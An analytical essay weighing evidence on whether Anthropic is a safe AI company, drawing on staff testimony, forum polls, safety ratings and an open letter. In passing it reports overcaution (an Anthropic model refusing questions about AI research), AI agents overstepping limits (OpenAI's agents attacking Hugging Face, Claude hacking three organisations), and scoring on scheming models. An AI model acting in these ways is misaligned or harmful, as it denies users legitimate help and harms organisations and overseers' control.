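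80,000 Hours tells anyone who joins to stay ready to quit. Pay is high and often rewards people for staying, so some remain longer than they think they should. 80,000 Hours also advises employees to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company. It rejects the excuse that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway, because the company presumably chose the person it expected to do that job best.

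### Carlsmith joins

Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in early 2019 and came to lead a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the written specification of how it should behave.

Carlsmith acknowledged a serious objection to his new job, which is that improving a model's specification won't help much if the main danger comes from models that disobey it. He gave this argument some weight, but replied that a model could also do great harm while obeying a badly written specification, and that the line between obeying and disobeying isn't always clear. He was "less sure than I'd like to be" that Anthropic does more good than harm, but didn't think his decision to take the job depended on that.

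He also acknowledged what might distort his judgement. The company could turn out to be an echo chamber, and owning its shares could make him reluctant to push for anything that hurt sales, so he planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably. He and Anthropic had agreed that he needed its approval only for writing about his work there, and could otherwise write freely in his own name. He still expected informal pressure, and said that being unable to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. He thought he was more likely to leave for better work elsewhere.

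Carlsmith also admitted that he was adding to a concentration of safety researchers at one company. That concentration could encourage groupthink, make people less willing to criticise Anthropic, and leave the field badly exposed if the company fails or goes wrong.

One reader thought Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for not taking the job, and suggested that he work towards an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently. The post is unusually candid, but he wrote it before starting work at Anthropic, so it is evidence only of how a careful outsider judged the company.

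### Sharma and Coxon leave, Hubinger stays

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from early 2025. His work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. When he resigned in February 2026, he wrote a letter in which he warned of a world "in peril" and hinted at tensions inside the company, but Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, found it painfully short of specifics. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma says he only wanted to say goodbye honestly and hadn't expected so much attention. His seniority makes the letter worth noticing, but readers can't tell from it which decisions troubled him.

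Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, was much more direct when he resigned on 8 September 2026. More than 100 million people saw his posts. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Some headlines put it at three years, but he had spent most of that time at OpenAI.

He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. In posts reproduced in Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake. People at Anthropic, he said, understood it well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

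Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear of catastrophe in private. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He predicted that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. Critics who cite his resignation as proof that Anthropic already does this are claiming more than he did.

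According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he thought OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more achievable. But he doubted that such agreements would be enough to prevent a global race, and said that preventing one might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

He left about two months before he would have received his first stock, which Anthropic's employees get after six months. Staying until then would have taken him to roughly the month of the stock market listing. He also said he was leaving the industry. Giving up the stock shows that he believed what he wrote, though it doesn't make his predictions any more accurate.

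*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. The fullest reply came from Hubinger, who leads alignment science there. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger said Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

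Hubinger knows the state of this research as well as anyone at the company and had no obvious reason to make it sound worse than it is. Stanciuc thinks he and Coxon face the same trap, in which everyone sees the risk but nobody thinks it would help to be the only one to stop. They disagree about whether that is a good enough reason to continue.

### Zarkesh's argument about competitive altruism

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026. He began with reinforcement learning research on models that operate computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He left partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, tries to explain how well-meaning people could end up doing harm. His argument,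 which one might call the problem of competitive altruism, goes like this:

1. Anthropic selects people who care about others, and they sincerely believe that it is more likely than its competitors to do good.
2. If that is true, keeping Anthropic ahead is itself a way of doing good.
3. Any safety measure that might cost Anthropic its position therefore seems to have a moral cost as well as a commercial one, so compromises become easier to justify.
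4. The case for staying ahead depends on distrusting whoever would lead instead. This gives Anthropic a reason to go on thinking badly of its rivals, especially OpenAI.
5. Slowing the whole industry down requires companies to trust one another, so that distrust makes an agreement harder to reach.

Some made-up figures illustrate the third step. Suppose Anthropic's staff think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if their company builds the decisive system first, a 20% chance if a rival does, and a 50% chance that Anthropic will be first. A new safeguard would slow Anthropic down and cut its chance of being first to 40%. That alone adds 0.1 × (20 − 10) = 1 percentage point of risk. The safeguard helps only in the 40% of cases in which Anthropic is still first, so it has to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own system by more than 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 points to be worthwhile.

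| Risk if a rival builds it | Reduction needed in Anthropic's 10% risk |
|---|---|
| 12% | 0.5 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 40% | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 10 points |

If staff put the rival's figure above 50%, even a safeguard that made Anthropic's own system perfectly safe would seem not worth adopting. If the rival really is that dangerous, refusing the safeguard does lower the total risk. But a high estimate would also justify the work of the staff who make it.

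Zarkesh thinks the same incentive affects individuals. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful. He says he didn't recognise the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left.

As evidence for the third step, he says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to think it desirable to advance towards recursive self-improvement. His account agrees with what several outsiders remember Anthropic's leaders saying, but Zarkesh arrived seven months after the release of Claude 3 Opus, so he probably knows the early part secondhand. He also cites the end of the unilateral pause commitment and a reversal over zero data retention, an option under which Anthropic doesn't keep business customers' data. Anthropic had decided to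 end the option, then kept it.

He reports first-hand that the bar seemed very high for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind. He doesn't describe a particular meeting or proposal, so the claim is hard to check.

Zarkesh thinks Amodei cares immensely about the world, and he praises Anthropic's alignment research, its openness, its work with politicians and its warnings about AI. He also counts the embedded evaluators, the delayed training run and the transfer of staff to safety work as meaningful unilateral sacrifices. Still, he finds Anthropic's net impact hard to justify. He thinks it accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who learned from its models through distillation. He worries more that Anthropic's hostile view of China and of its competitors has held back cooperation.

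Zarkesh's example of a rival acting in good faith is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Frontier companies normally guard these figures closely because they reveal how fast pretraining is improving. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", since OpenAI had no assurance that anyone else would do the same. He concedes that OpenAI may prefer this measure because it suits its competitive position, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. But he argues that every way of pacing AI development will be open to some reasonable objection, and he fears that Anthropic won't be able to tell its real objections from its self-interested ones.

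The argument is weakest where it suggests that distrust is excessive because there is a motive for it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators are stricter than Anthropic's, so some wariness seems justified. Zarkesh changed his mind partly through conversations with employees of other AI companies, who have their own reasons to describe their employers as responsible. The sacrifices he praises suggest that Anthropic can meet the high standard he describes, at least when that means losing only weeks.

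Anthropic could answer him by publishing its own perplexity figures. If it thinks perplexity is the wrong measure, it could propose another and commit in advance to accepting the result, even an unfavorable one. If it kept rejecting measures without offering a workable alternative, his explanation would be much more convincing.

### What testimony can show

Anthropic's employees are a poor sample of informed opinion. Suppose 1,000 researchers consider working at Anthropic and 300 of them think the company does good. If only those 300 apply, nearly everyone it hires will approve of it, although 70% of those who considered working there did not. 80,000 Hours expects most staff to be honest about why they believe in their company, but similarly warns applicants that listening to them without question will give a biased picture.

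A second problem is that their shares give them an interest in a high share price. One employee, answering questions under Carlsmith's announcement, had made a legally binding pledge to allocate half of their equity to charity and expected to give away most of the rest. Like the founders' pledge, this reduces that interest but doesn't remove it.

Public accounts from people who left are also unrepresentative, since those who leave for a better job rarely publish their reasons. Zarkesh says not many people leave, but gives no figure. Even a very low departure rate would be ambiguous. Staff might stay because they approve of what they see, or because leaving means giving up unvested stock in a company whose valuation rose more than twentyfold between March 2025 and the listing.

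It helps to separate what each person observed from what he inferred.

| Person | Work and dates at Anthropic | Observed | Inferred or predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Claude's character; from November 2025 | Nothing yet when he wrote | Anthropic probably does more good than harm |
| Sharma | Safeguards research; 2023 to February 2026 | Tensions he didn't specify | The world is in peril |
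| Coxon | Pretraining research; four months to September 2026 | Private fear among senior people; no case of safety losing to competition | Racing will lead companies to cut corners |
| Hubinger | Leads alignment science; still there | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Over 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade |
| Zarkesh | Reinforcement learning, then infrastructure; October 2024 to about August 2026 | A high bar for decisions that might cost Anthropic its position | Anthropic's net impact is hard to justify |

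Most of the claims people repeat come from the last column, where working at Anthropic helps least. Insiders deserve more trust about what their company has and hasn't done, especially when they say something that doesn't suit their case. For this reason, Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is good evidence. So is Coxon's statement that he saw no safety compromise, though he had only four months to see one.

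None of the five accuses Anthropic's staff of pretending to care. That is useful evidence that the company's concern about safety isn't only marketing, but it rebuts few of the critics' other charges. A commenter on *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, didn't doubt that Anthropic's employees have integrity, but thought it "no match for the forces that they are being tested with". Zarkesh and Coxon make a similar complaint. Their accounts aren't fully independent, because Zarkesh wrote more than two months after Coxon's posts had spread worldwide.

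An independent researcher could learn more by interviewing everyone who left Anthropic in 2025 and 2026, for any reason, and asking each to describe one occasion when safety and speed conflicted and what the company did. Anthropic could make this easier by confirming in writing that former staff are free to answer.

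## Polls and expert ratings of Anthropic

Few current or former staff speak in public, and those who do are self-selected. Polls cover more people, but there seems to be no representative survey of the safety community's opinion of Anthropic. A limited search found no 2026 poll on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or X that included a question naming the company and reported the votes. Older polls are small and mostly about other topics. Organisations that grade AI companies have been more systematic, and they have repeatedly ranked Anthropic first while giving it low marks.

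### What the polls asked

The most direct poll on this question was a 2024 LessWrong thread, *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss*, where readers could agree or disagree with the statement "I think Anthropic's counterfactual impact in the world has been net positive in expectation." Archived copies don't include the vote counts. The thread was meant to find topics worth debating, and anyone could add a statement.

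One result is known only secondhand, from a participant who noted that the statement "Deploying Claude 3 increased AI risk" had drawn a lot of disagreement. The voters who disagreed did not necessarily approve of Anthropic. Another participant thought Claude 3 had done little damage, partly because its benchmark results were less impressive than advertised, but said that Anthropic overall had caused a lot of harm by driving the AI race and distorting the incentives of people who work on safety.

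In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, Denkenberger (2025) polled readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that August on two statements. For "We should slow AI down", voters chose from 21 positions, ranging from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building human-level AI. For "Individuals should not accelerate AI", they chose from 11, ranging from accepting capabilities work at a less safe company, through safety work at a safer one, to accepting only work or donations aimed at a pause.

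For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what big mistakes the safety community had made. The most common themes in their answers included supporting the leading AI companies, and so feeding a race, and campaigning for an unhelpful pause.

| Poll or survey | Question | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss*, 2024 | Has Anthropic's counterfactual impact been net positive in expectation? | Unknown | Unknown |
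| The same thread | Did deploying Claude 3 increase AI risk? | Unknown | "Lots of disagreement", according to a participant |
| Denkenberger, August 2025 | Should we slow AI down? | 39 | 13% never build it; 26% pause now in some form; 21% pause after a trigger; 31% other regulation; 5% neutral; 5% accelerate in a safe US company |
| Denkenberger, August 2025 | Should individuals avoid accelerating AI? | 27 | 67–74% accept working at an AI company in some role, about half of them in capabilities; 26% reject investing |
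| McLean, 2023–2024 | What big mistakes has the safety community made? | 17 | Several themes, including support for leading companies |

Neither 2025 poll named Anthropic. Many voters probably took "safer lab" to mean Anthropic, but anyone who thought Google DeepMind was safer would have answered about that company instead.

Choosing a position on the personal scale also meant accepting all the milder ones, and investing in AI companies counted as milder than doing safety work at a safer company. One commenter accepted the safety job but not the investment, so no position on the scale matched his view. He also pointed out that "OK to" means permissible, which is a lower standard than best. Denkenberger offered this as a possible reason why voters seemed more tolerant of individuals who speed up AI than of policies that do.

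McLean didn't ask his interviewees directly about support for AI companies, so those who criticised it did so unprompted, which makes their answers more telling. But he warns that people who didn't mention it may still have agreed with the criticism. Nobody from MIRI was available, and its staff would probably have been among the harshest critics. The interviews also ended before Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus.

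### How little thirty votes can show

Suppose 30 people answer an open forum poll and 18 of them agree that Anthropic has done more good than harm. That is 60%, which sounds like a clear majority. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true opinion that fits the result reasonably well:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share who agree, n is the number of voters, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 30, the formula gives (0.664 ± 0.187) / 1.128, or about 42% to 75%. The poll therefore doesn't rule out that most of the community thinks Anthropic has done harm.

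If the share stayed at 60%, 100 voters would narrow the interval to about 50% to 69%, and 1,000 voters would narrow it to about 57% to 63%. Denkenberger's lower figure for the share of people who accept working at an AI company corresponds to 18 of 27 voters, with an interval of 48% to 81%.

These intervals account only for random sampling error, but forum voters aren't a random sample. Suppose a community of 1,000 people is evenly split over Anthropic. If 3.6% of its supporters vote but only 2.4% of its critics do, the poll gets 18 votes in favour and 12 against, which is 60% support. Ten times as many votes in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around 60%, although true support is 50%.

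Employee votes add to this problem, because Anthropic's staff read and post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and have a stronger reason than most readers to vote in a poll about their employer. If six of the 18 favourable votes came from staff, the other votes would be split evenly, 12 to 12. But excluding staff isn't obviously right, since they belong to the safety community and know the company best. A good poll would record where voters work and whether they own Anthropic shares, and give the results with and without employees and shareholders.

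Critics of Anthropic, by contrast, may feel pressure to stay quiet. One participant in the 2024 thread noted that LessWrong polls of this type rely on people stating their opinions publicly. A researcher who hopes for a job at Anthropic, or a grant from someone who works there, might not want to vote against it under their own name.

### What voters were agreeing to

Small changes in wording can reverse a vote. One statement in the 2024 thread was about whether Anthropic's staff had told people that the company was committed to not advancing the frontier. A reader objected that the word "meaningfully" was missing, and the person who wrote the statement added it. The reader then changed their vote from "no" to "yes".

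"Net positive in expectation" is even more open to interpretation. A voter who thinks Anthropic has probably done slight harm but has a small chance of preventing a catastrophe might agree with the statement, while another voter with the same beliefs might overlook "in expectation" and disagree.

The word "counterfactual" also leaves voters to imagine what would have happened without the company. Another LessWrong thread, *Poll For Topics of Discussion and Disagreement*, was much more specific. Voters were asked whether at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind was net positive compared with a world in which a time-travelling activist had paid the founders billions of dollars to leave the industry for 30 years. This comparison rules out the possibility that Anthropic's founders would have stayed at OpenAI and built the same models there. But because the statement covers three companies,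 someone who thinks Anthropic is net negative could still agree with it because of DeepMind alone.

Most of these problems have known fixes. A researcher could draw a random sample from a defined list, such as people who have recently published safety papers and the staff of safety non-profits, and promise them anonymity. The survey would ask separately how Anthropic compares with its rivals, what its net impact is, and whether respondents trust it. It would also help to survey more than one group. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a set of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the same questions to forum readers and to a panel of 15 alignment researchers. A large gap between the two groups would at least be a reason not to treat either as representative of the field.

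### Minus 75 per dollar

A forum exchange shows why the questions should be kept separate. A reader who used to think Anthropic was quite different from other AI companies asked others to rate each company's influence on the future per dollar spent, on a scale where the worst company would get −100 and a company that did good could get a positive number.

One commenter set the average company at −100 and gave Anthropic a median estimate of −75. The commenter thought Anthropic made things worse on balance by adding competition, but that a superintelligence controlled by Anthropic would be a bit less likely to kill everyone than one controlled by anybody else. The commenter also estimated that most AI companies care roughly 10% as much about safety as they should, and that Anthropic cares roughly 15% as much as it should.

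This person prefers Anthropic to its rivals but still thinks it does harm. A poll that offered only "support" or "oppose" would record only one of those views.

The commenter was also unsure of the estimate, and put a significant probability, though below 50%, on Anthropic being the worst company of all in its actual consequences, because it takes more care than the others but still not enough, which might create a false sense of security and prevent good regulation. Another participant was unsure of the relative numbers by orders of magnitude, but thought they were all negative and that Anthropic did more damage than OpenAI.

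A rating per dollar doesn't account for how much a company spends. If a company is rated −75 per dollar and an average rival is rated −100, the company does 1.5 times as much harm in total when it spends twice as much.

Anthropic's net effect also depends on where its money would otherwise have gone. Suppose the −75 covers only the direct effect of Anthropic's spending (the commenter seems to have included some of the effect of competition). If a share f of that money would have gone to average companies instead, the net effect per dollar is −75 + 100f, which is positive only if f is above 75%. By this version of the replaceability argument, someone who accepts the −75 could still favour Anthropic if they think nearly all of its investors and engineers would have gone to OpenAI.

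Nobody should treat −75 as a measurement. It is one person's guess on an invented scale.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Ratings by organisations rely on published evidence and named reviewers. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a C+ overall, the best grade among nine companies, and a D+ for existential safety.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, the advocacy group where Nathan Calvin works. The experts applied absolute standards and decided for themselves how much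 each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
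| Overall score | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) |

On the institute's numerical scale, an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. The letter grades make small differences in score look larger. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C when its score dropped from 2.31 in the previous edition to 2.28, and Anthropic's 2.66 was just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-.

Each domain counts for one-sixth of the total, which favors a company that does worse on existential safety than on everything else. Without that domain, Anthropic's average would be about 2.9, a B-. If existential safety counted for half of the total, its average would be between 2.1 and 2.3, a C. This is a range because the published letter grade only places the domain score between 1.3 and 1.7. Anthropic would rank first in either case.

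The reviewers can also disagree sharply about how good the companies are and still produce a reliable ranking. Suppose a lenient reviewer gives Anthropic 3.0 and OpenAI 2.7, and a harsh one gives them 1.0 and 0.7. Both rate Anthropic higher, but they are two whole grades apart, so the averages of 2.0 and 1.7 are a poor guide to how safe either company is. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far apart the real reviewers were. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so part of the difference between Anthropic's B+ for information sharing and its D+ for existential safety could come from different graders.

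Still, the low grade for existential safety fits what the experts wrote. This domain covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of its own models, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic publishes a great deal of research but got a D+. Panellists called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate" and questioned its reliance on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". After companies received similar marks in December 2025, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that they were chasing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely. Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which supports Tegmark's criticism.

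Anthropic can deserve both a top rank and a poor grade, because the rank compares it with companies such as Meta or xAI, while the grade compares it with what the reviewers think the danger requires.

### Changes over time, and what the index misses

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, in December 2024, gave Anthropic a C and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, according to the United Nations University. Anthropic had reached a C+ by December 2025, with a score of 2.67 (*AI Safety Index*, 2025). Its existential safety grade rose from D to D+ in the next edition, while its risk assessment grade fell from B to C+.

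The most surprising change is in safety frameworks, where Anthropic rose from C+ to B- even though it had dropped its unilateral pause commitment in the meantime. The reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" across the industry, and the institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to restore the commitment. But the index also credits the company with a comparatively detailed framework and promises of third-party audits. Someone who thinks the pause commitment was the whole point of the policy would have weighed these differently. The panel had also gained a member, so even a real change in the average may not reflect a change in the company.

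The institute reports that reviewers also objected to Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between Claude and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Dario Amodei said he didn't know how Claude had been used, and that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic still got the best grade for current harms, a domain that also covers benchmark results, privacy and watermarking.

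The grade is based on evidence up to June, so the reviewers couldn't consider Claude's hacking of three organisations, which Anthropic disclosed at the end of July, or the draft federal bill. They also couldn't credit the company for giving METR employee-level access or for delaying its training run.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report, or easily tell a company that does little from one that publishes little. It couldn't assess spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Anthropic's best grade is for information sharing, so some of its lead in other categories may come from giving reviewers more to read. Companies also get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's questionnaire. None of the 37 indicators measures whether a company makes its rivals move faster, so a critic who believes that Anthropic's main harm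 is acceleration could accept every grade.

### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has also put Anthropic first each time. In October, Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that Anthropic had scored 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", and xAI got zero. SaferAI reportedly cut Anthropic's score to 1.9 after it issued version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy later that month. The cut was only 6% of the scale, but it is a rare case of a rater marking Anthropic down for a particular policy revision.

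By July 2025 SaferAI was using percentages. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), it rated companies on 65 criteria, with 0% meaning that a company's framework didn't mention the principle and 100% meaning exemplary practice. Anthropic got 35% and OpenAI 33%. Anthropic's original score of 2.2 out of 5 would be 44%, but the change of scale makes the size of the drop uncertain.

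SaferAI's fullest account of its method is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares 12 companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage, and a defender could say that it is unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power. But Anthropic also fell short of practices already in use in its own industry. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51% if it matched the best existing practice among the 12 companies on each criterion, and Anthropic scored only two-thirds of that.

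Stelling and colleagues checked whether each company had made a commitment in writing, without judging the commitment's quality, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They credited only Anthropic, of the 12 companies, with documenting something like an executive risk officer. Every company, including Anthropic, scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate.

In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%. These scores are the clearest example of how a company can come first without doing well at the hardest tasks. The table shows Anthropic's mark in each category multiplied by the category's weight.

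| Category | Weight | Anthropic's mark | Points towards total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.9 |
| Preventing harm from scheming models | 21% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.5 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 1.4 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.4 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 2.8 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.8 |

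More than three-quarters of Anthropic's points came from testing models and research. It got almost nothing for guarding against models that secretly work against their developers, or for preparing to keep out the most capable attackers. Google DeepMind did better on both, with 8% and 5%. It also scored higher on planning, with 26% to Anthropic's 14%. Someone who cares mostly about those three categories would have ranked Google DeepMind first. These scores are more than a year old, and Anthropic has since changed its models and policies.

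The three ratings that put Anthropic first aren't fully independent. The Future of Life Institute's own panel did its grading, but it used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the safety frameworks domain and AI Lab Watch's record of published research for existential safety. SaferAI's main funders in 2024 included Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, while Tegmark has urged people to think twice before buying the company's shares. Since raters with such different ties agree that Anthropic leads, favouritism is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to rule out that Anthropic leads because the raters all rely on what companies publish.

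## Public statements for and against the company

In July 2026 Max Tegmark's institute gave Anthropic a C+, the best grade of any AI company. In November he signed an open letter stating that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The two judgements are compatible, since a C+ is not a high grade.

### What the MisAnthropic Statement claims

The letter was *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center for AI Safety led the effort and published the text on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In a short introduction, the organisers write that Anthropic and its rivals are all racing to build superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. Only Anthropic, they add, portrays itself as a safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. Signatories endorse three sentences, which contain these charges:

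- Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, but is racing to build it first.
- It uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public.
- Meanwhile, it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for "self-serving regulation".
- It is making a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good", which people must reject.

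*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the examples the Center gave in its announcement. One is that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The listing prospectus supports this.

Another example is the February revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which did remove the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic announced that change and Holden Karnofsky defended it at length, so "quietly" is the wrong word for it. The word better describes the October 2024 footnote about careless competitors.

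The Center also accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills, which Mint identifies as bills in California and New York. Anthropic's letters and public comments give the accusation some support. The signatories don't mention that Anthropic later endorsed California's SB 53 when no other major AI company would.

Exame points out that the letter is an accusation about the company's stance, not a technical test of its models. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, argued that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening earlier commitments. This argument is mainly about trust, and the signatories don't compare Anthropic's safeguards with OpenAI's or estimate what the world would be like without Anthropic. They also don't ask for a particular law, a pause or a boycott, which probably made the letter easier for people with different aims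 to sign.

### Who signed it

The National reported at least 80 signatories, and the list published on 18 November had 92. Six days later there were more than 1,000, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter. The first 92 fall roughly into four groups by stated affiliation:

| Group | Approximate number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| People who work mainly on catastrophic risk from AI | 24 | Nate Soares of MIRI; Max Tegmark; Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution; Mikhail Samin |
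| Academics in other fields | 40 | Steven Pinker, psychologist; Oliver Hart, economist; Peter Scholze, mathematician |
| Technology founders and engineers, several of whom want faster or more open AI | 8 | Guillaume Verdon; George Hotz, founder of the tiny corp; Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face |
| Campaigners, writers and others | 20 | Bill McKibben, climate campaigner; Joanne Harris, novelist; Baburam Bhattarai, former prime minister of Nepal |

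The boundaries are debatable because Judea Pearl and Thomas Dietterich, for example, are in the second group but have spent much of their careers on AI. Still, people from the safety community make up only about a quarter of the list. Most of them campaign for a pause or strict limits, at organisations such as PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Some technical researchers signed too, including Irving and Stephen Casper. Nobody on the first list gave an affiliation with METR, Redwood Research or Apollo Research, which have sent staff to evaluate AI companies from the inside.

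Hendrycks told the press that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". They even disagree about what some of the Statement means. A safety campaigner would take "self-serving regulation" to mean regulation too weak to stop Anthropic, like the draft federal bill. But Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules so strict that only it can easily follow them. Someone who agrees with Sacks and someone who wants to ban superintelligence could both sign the sentence about regulation while disagreeing about how strict the law should be.

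Other complaints had little to do with catastrophe. In July, Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* reported that some software founders were angry at Anthropic for releasing products that competed with those of its customers and partners. Some saw one of these products, Claude Design, as a rival to the design company Figma, whose chief executive, Dylan Field, reportedly said at an event that Anthropic hadn't been "consistently candid in their communications". Researchers complained that a powerful Anthropic model refused to answer questions about AI research, and advocates of open-weight models thought the company exaggerated the dangers of those models. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on them.

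Because the list of signatories is so broad, it is harder for Anthropic to dismiss the Statement as a quarrel within the safety community, but the list is also a poor guide to what that community thinks. People who read the Statement and disagreed had no way to sign against it, so the count leaves them out. The growth to more than 1,000 names doesn't make the list a better guide, because anyone with an email address could sign through the website.

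A list of signatories shows only the minimum share of the safety community that endorses the Statement. In a hypothetical case where 240 of the signatories belonged to a safety community of 3,000 people, the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 100%, depending on what the other 2,760 thought.

The Center for AI Safety's earlier open letter, the 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, shows how much the wording matters. Its single sentence called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat*, the signatories included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. None of the five was on the first MisAnthropic list.

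It would have been strange for the three company heads to sign. Hinton and Bengio's absence is more interesting, but it doesn't show that they refused, or even that anyone asked them. Eliezer Yudkowsky was also missing from the first list, although MIRI's president signed.

### Whether safety groups agreed in private

Hendrycks says that some names are missing because safety groups agreed with the Statement in private but feared for their relationships or funding. Hiscott and Hendrycks also mention fears about careers, a "halo effect" around the company, and the co-founders' charitable pledge.

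The incentives Hendrycks describes do exist. Anthropic's founders and staff may soon be among the field's largest donors, evaluators need the company's permission to study its unreleased models, and young researchers may want to work there. The list of signatories also roughly fits his claim. Most groups that work with the company didn't sign, but groups that campaign against frontier companies did, and they have no access to lose and probably expect little money from Anthropic's staff.

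But the list would probably look much the same if nobody were afraid. Researchers who think working with AI companies is useful are more likely to join METR than PauseAI, and less likely to want to sign a letter calling one of those companies reckless. Fortune noted in September that departing researchers had mostly criticised OpenAI and that Anthropic had largely avoided such criticism. Here too, Anthropic's staff may have had less to complain about, or they may have been more reluctant to complain.

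Public criticism of Anthropic is good evidence that fear hasn't silenced everyone. METR, Ryan Greenblatt and some of Anthropic's employees have criticised the company despite working with it or for it, and Mowshowitz called its reply to critics of the draft bill inadequate.

Hendrycks could answer that this kind of criticism is less risky than signing the Statement. An evaluator can dispute a figure in a risk report and stay on good terms with the company, but would find it awkward to call the company's strategy a reckless grab for power and then ask for access to its offices.

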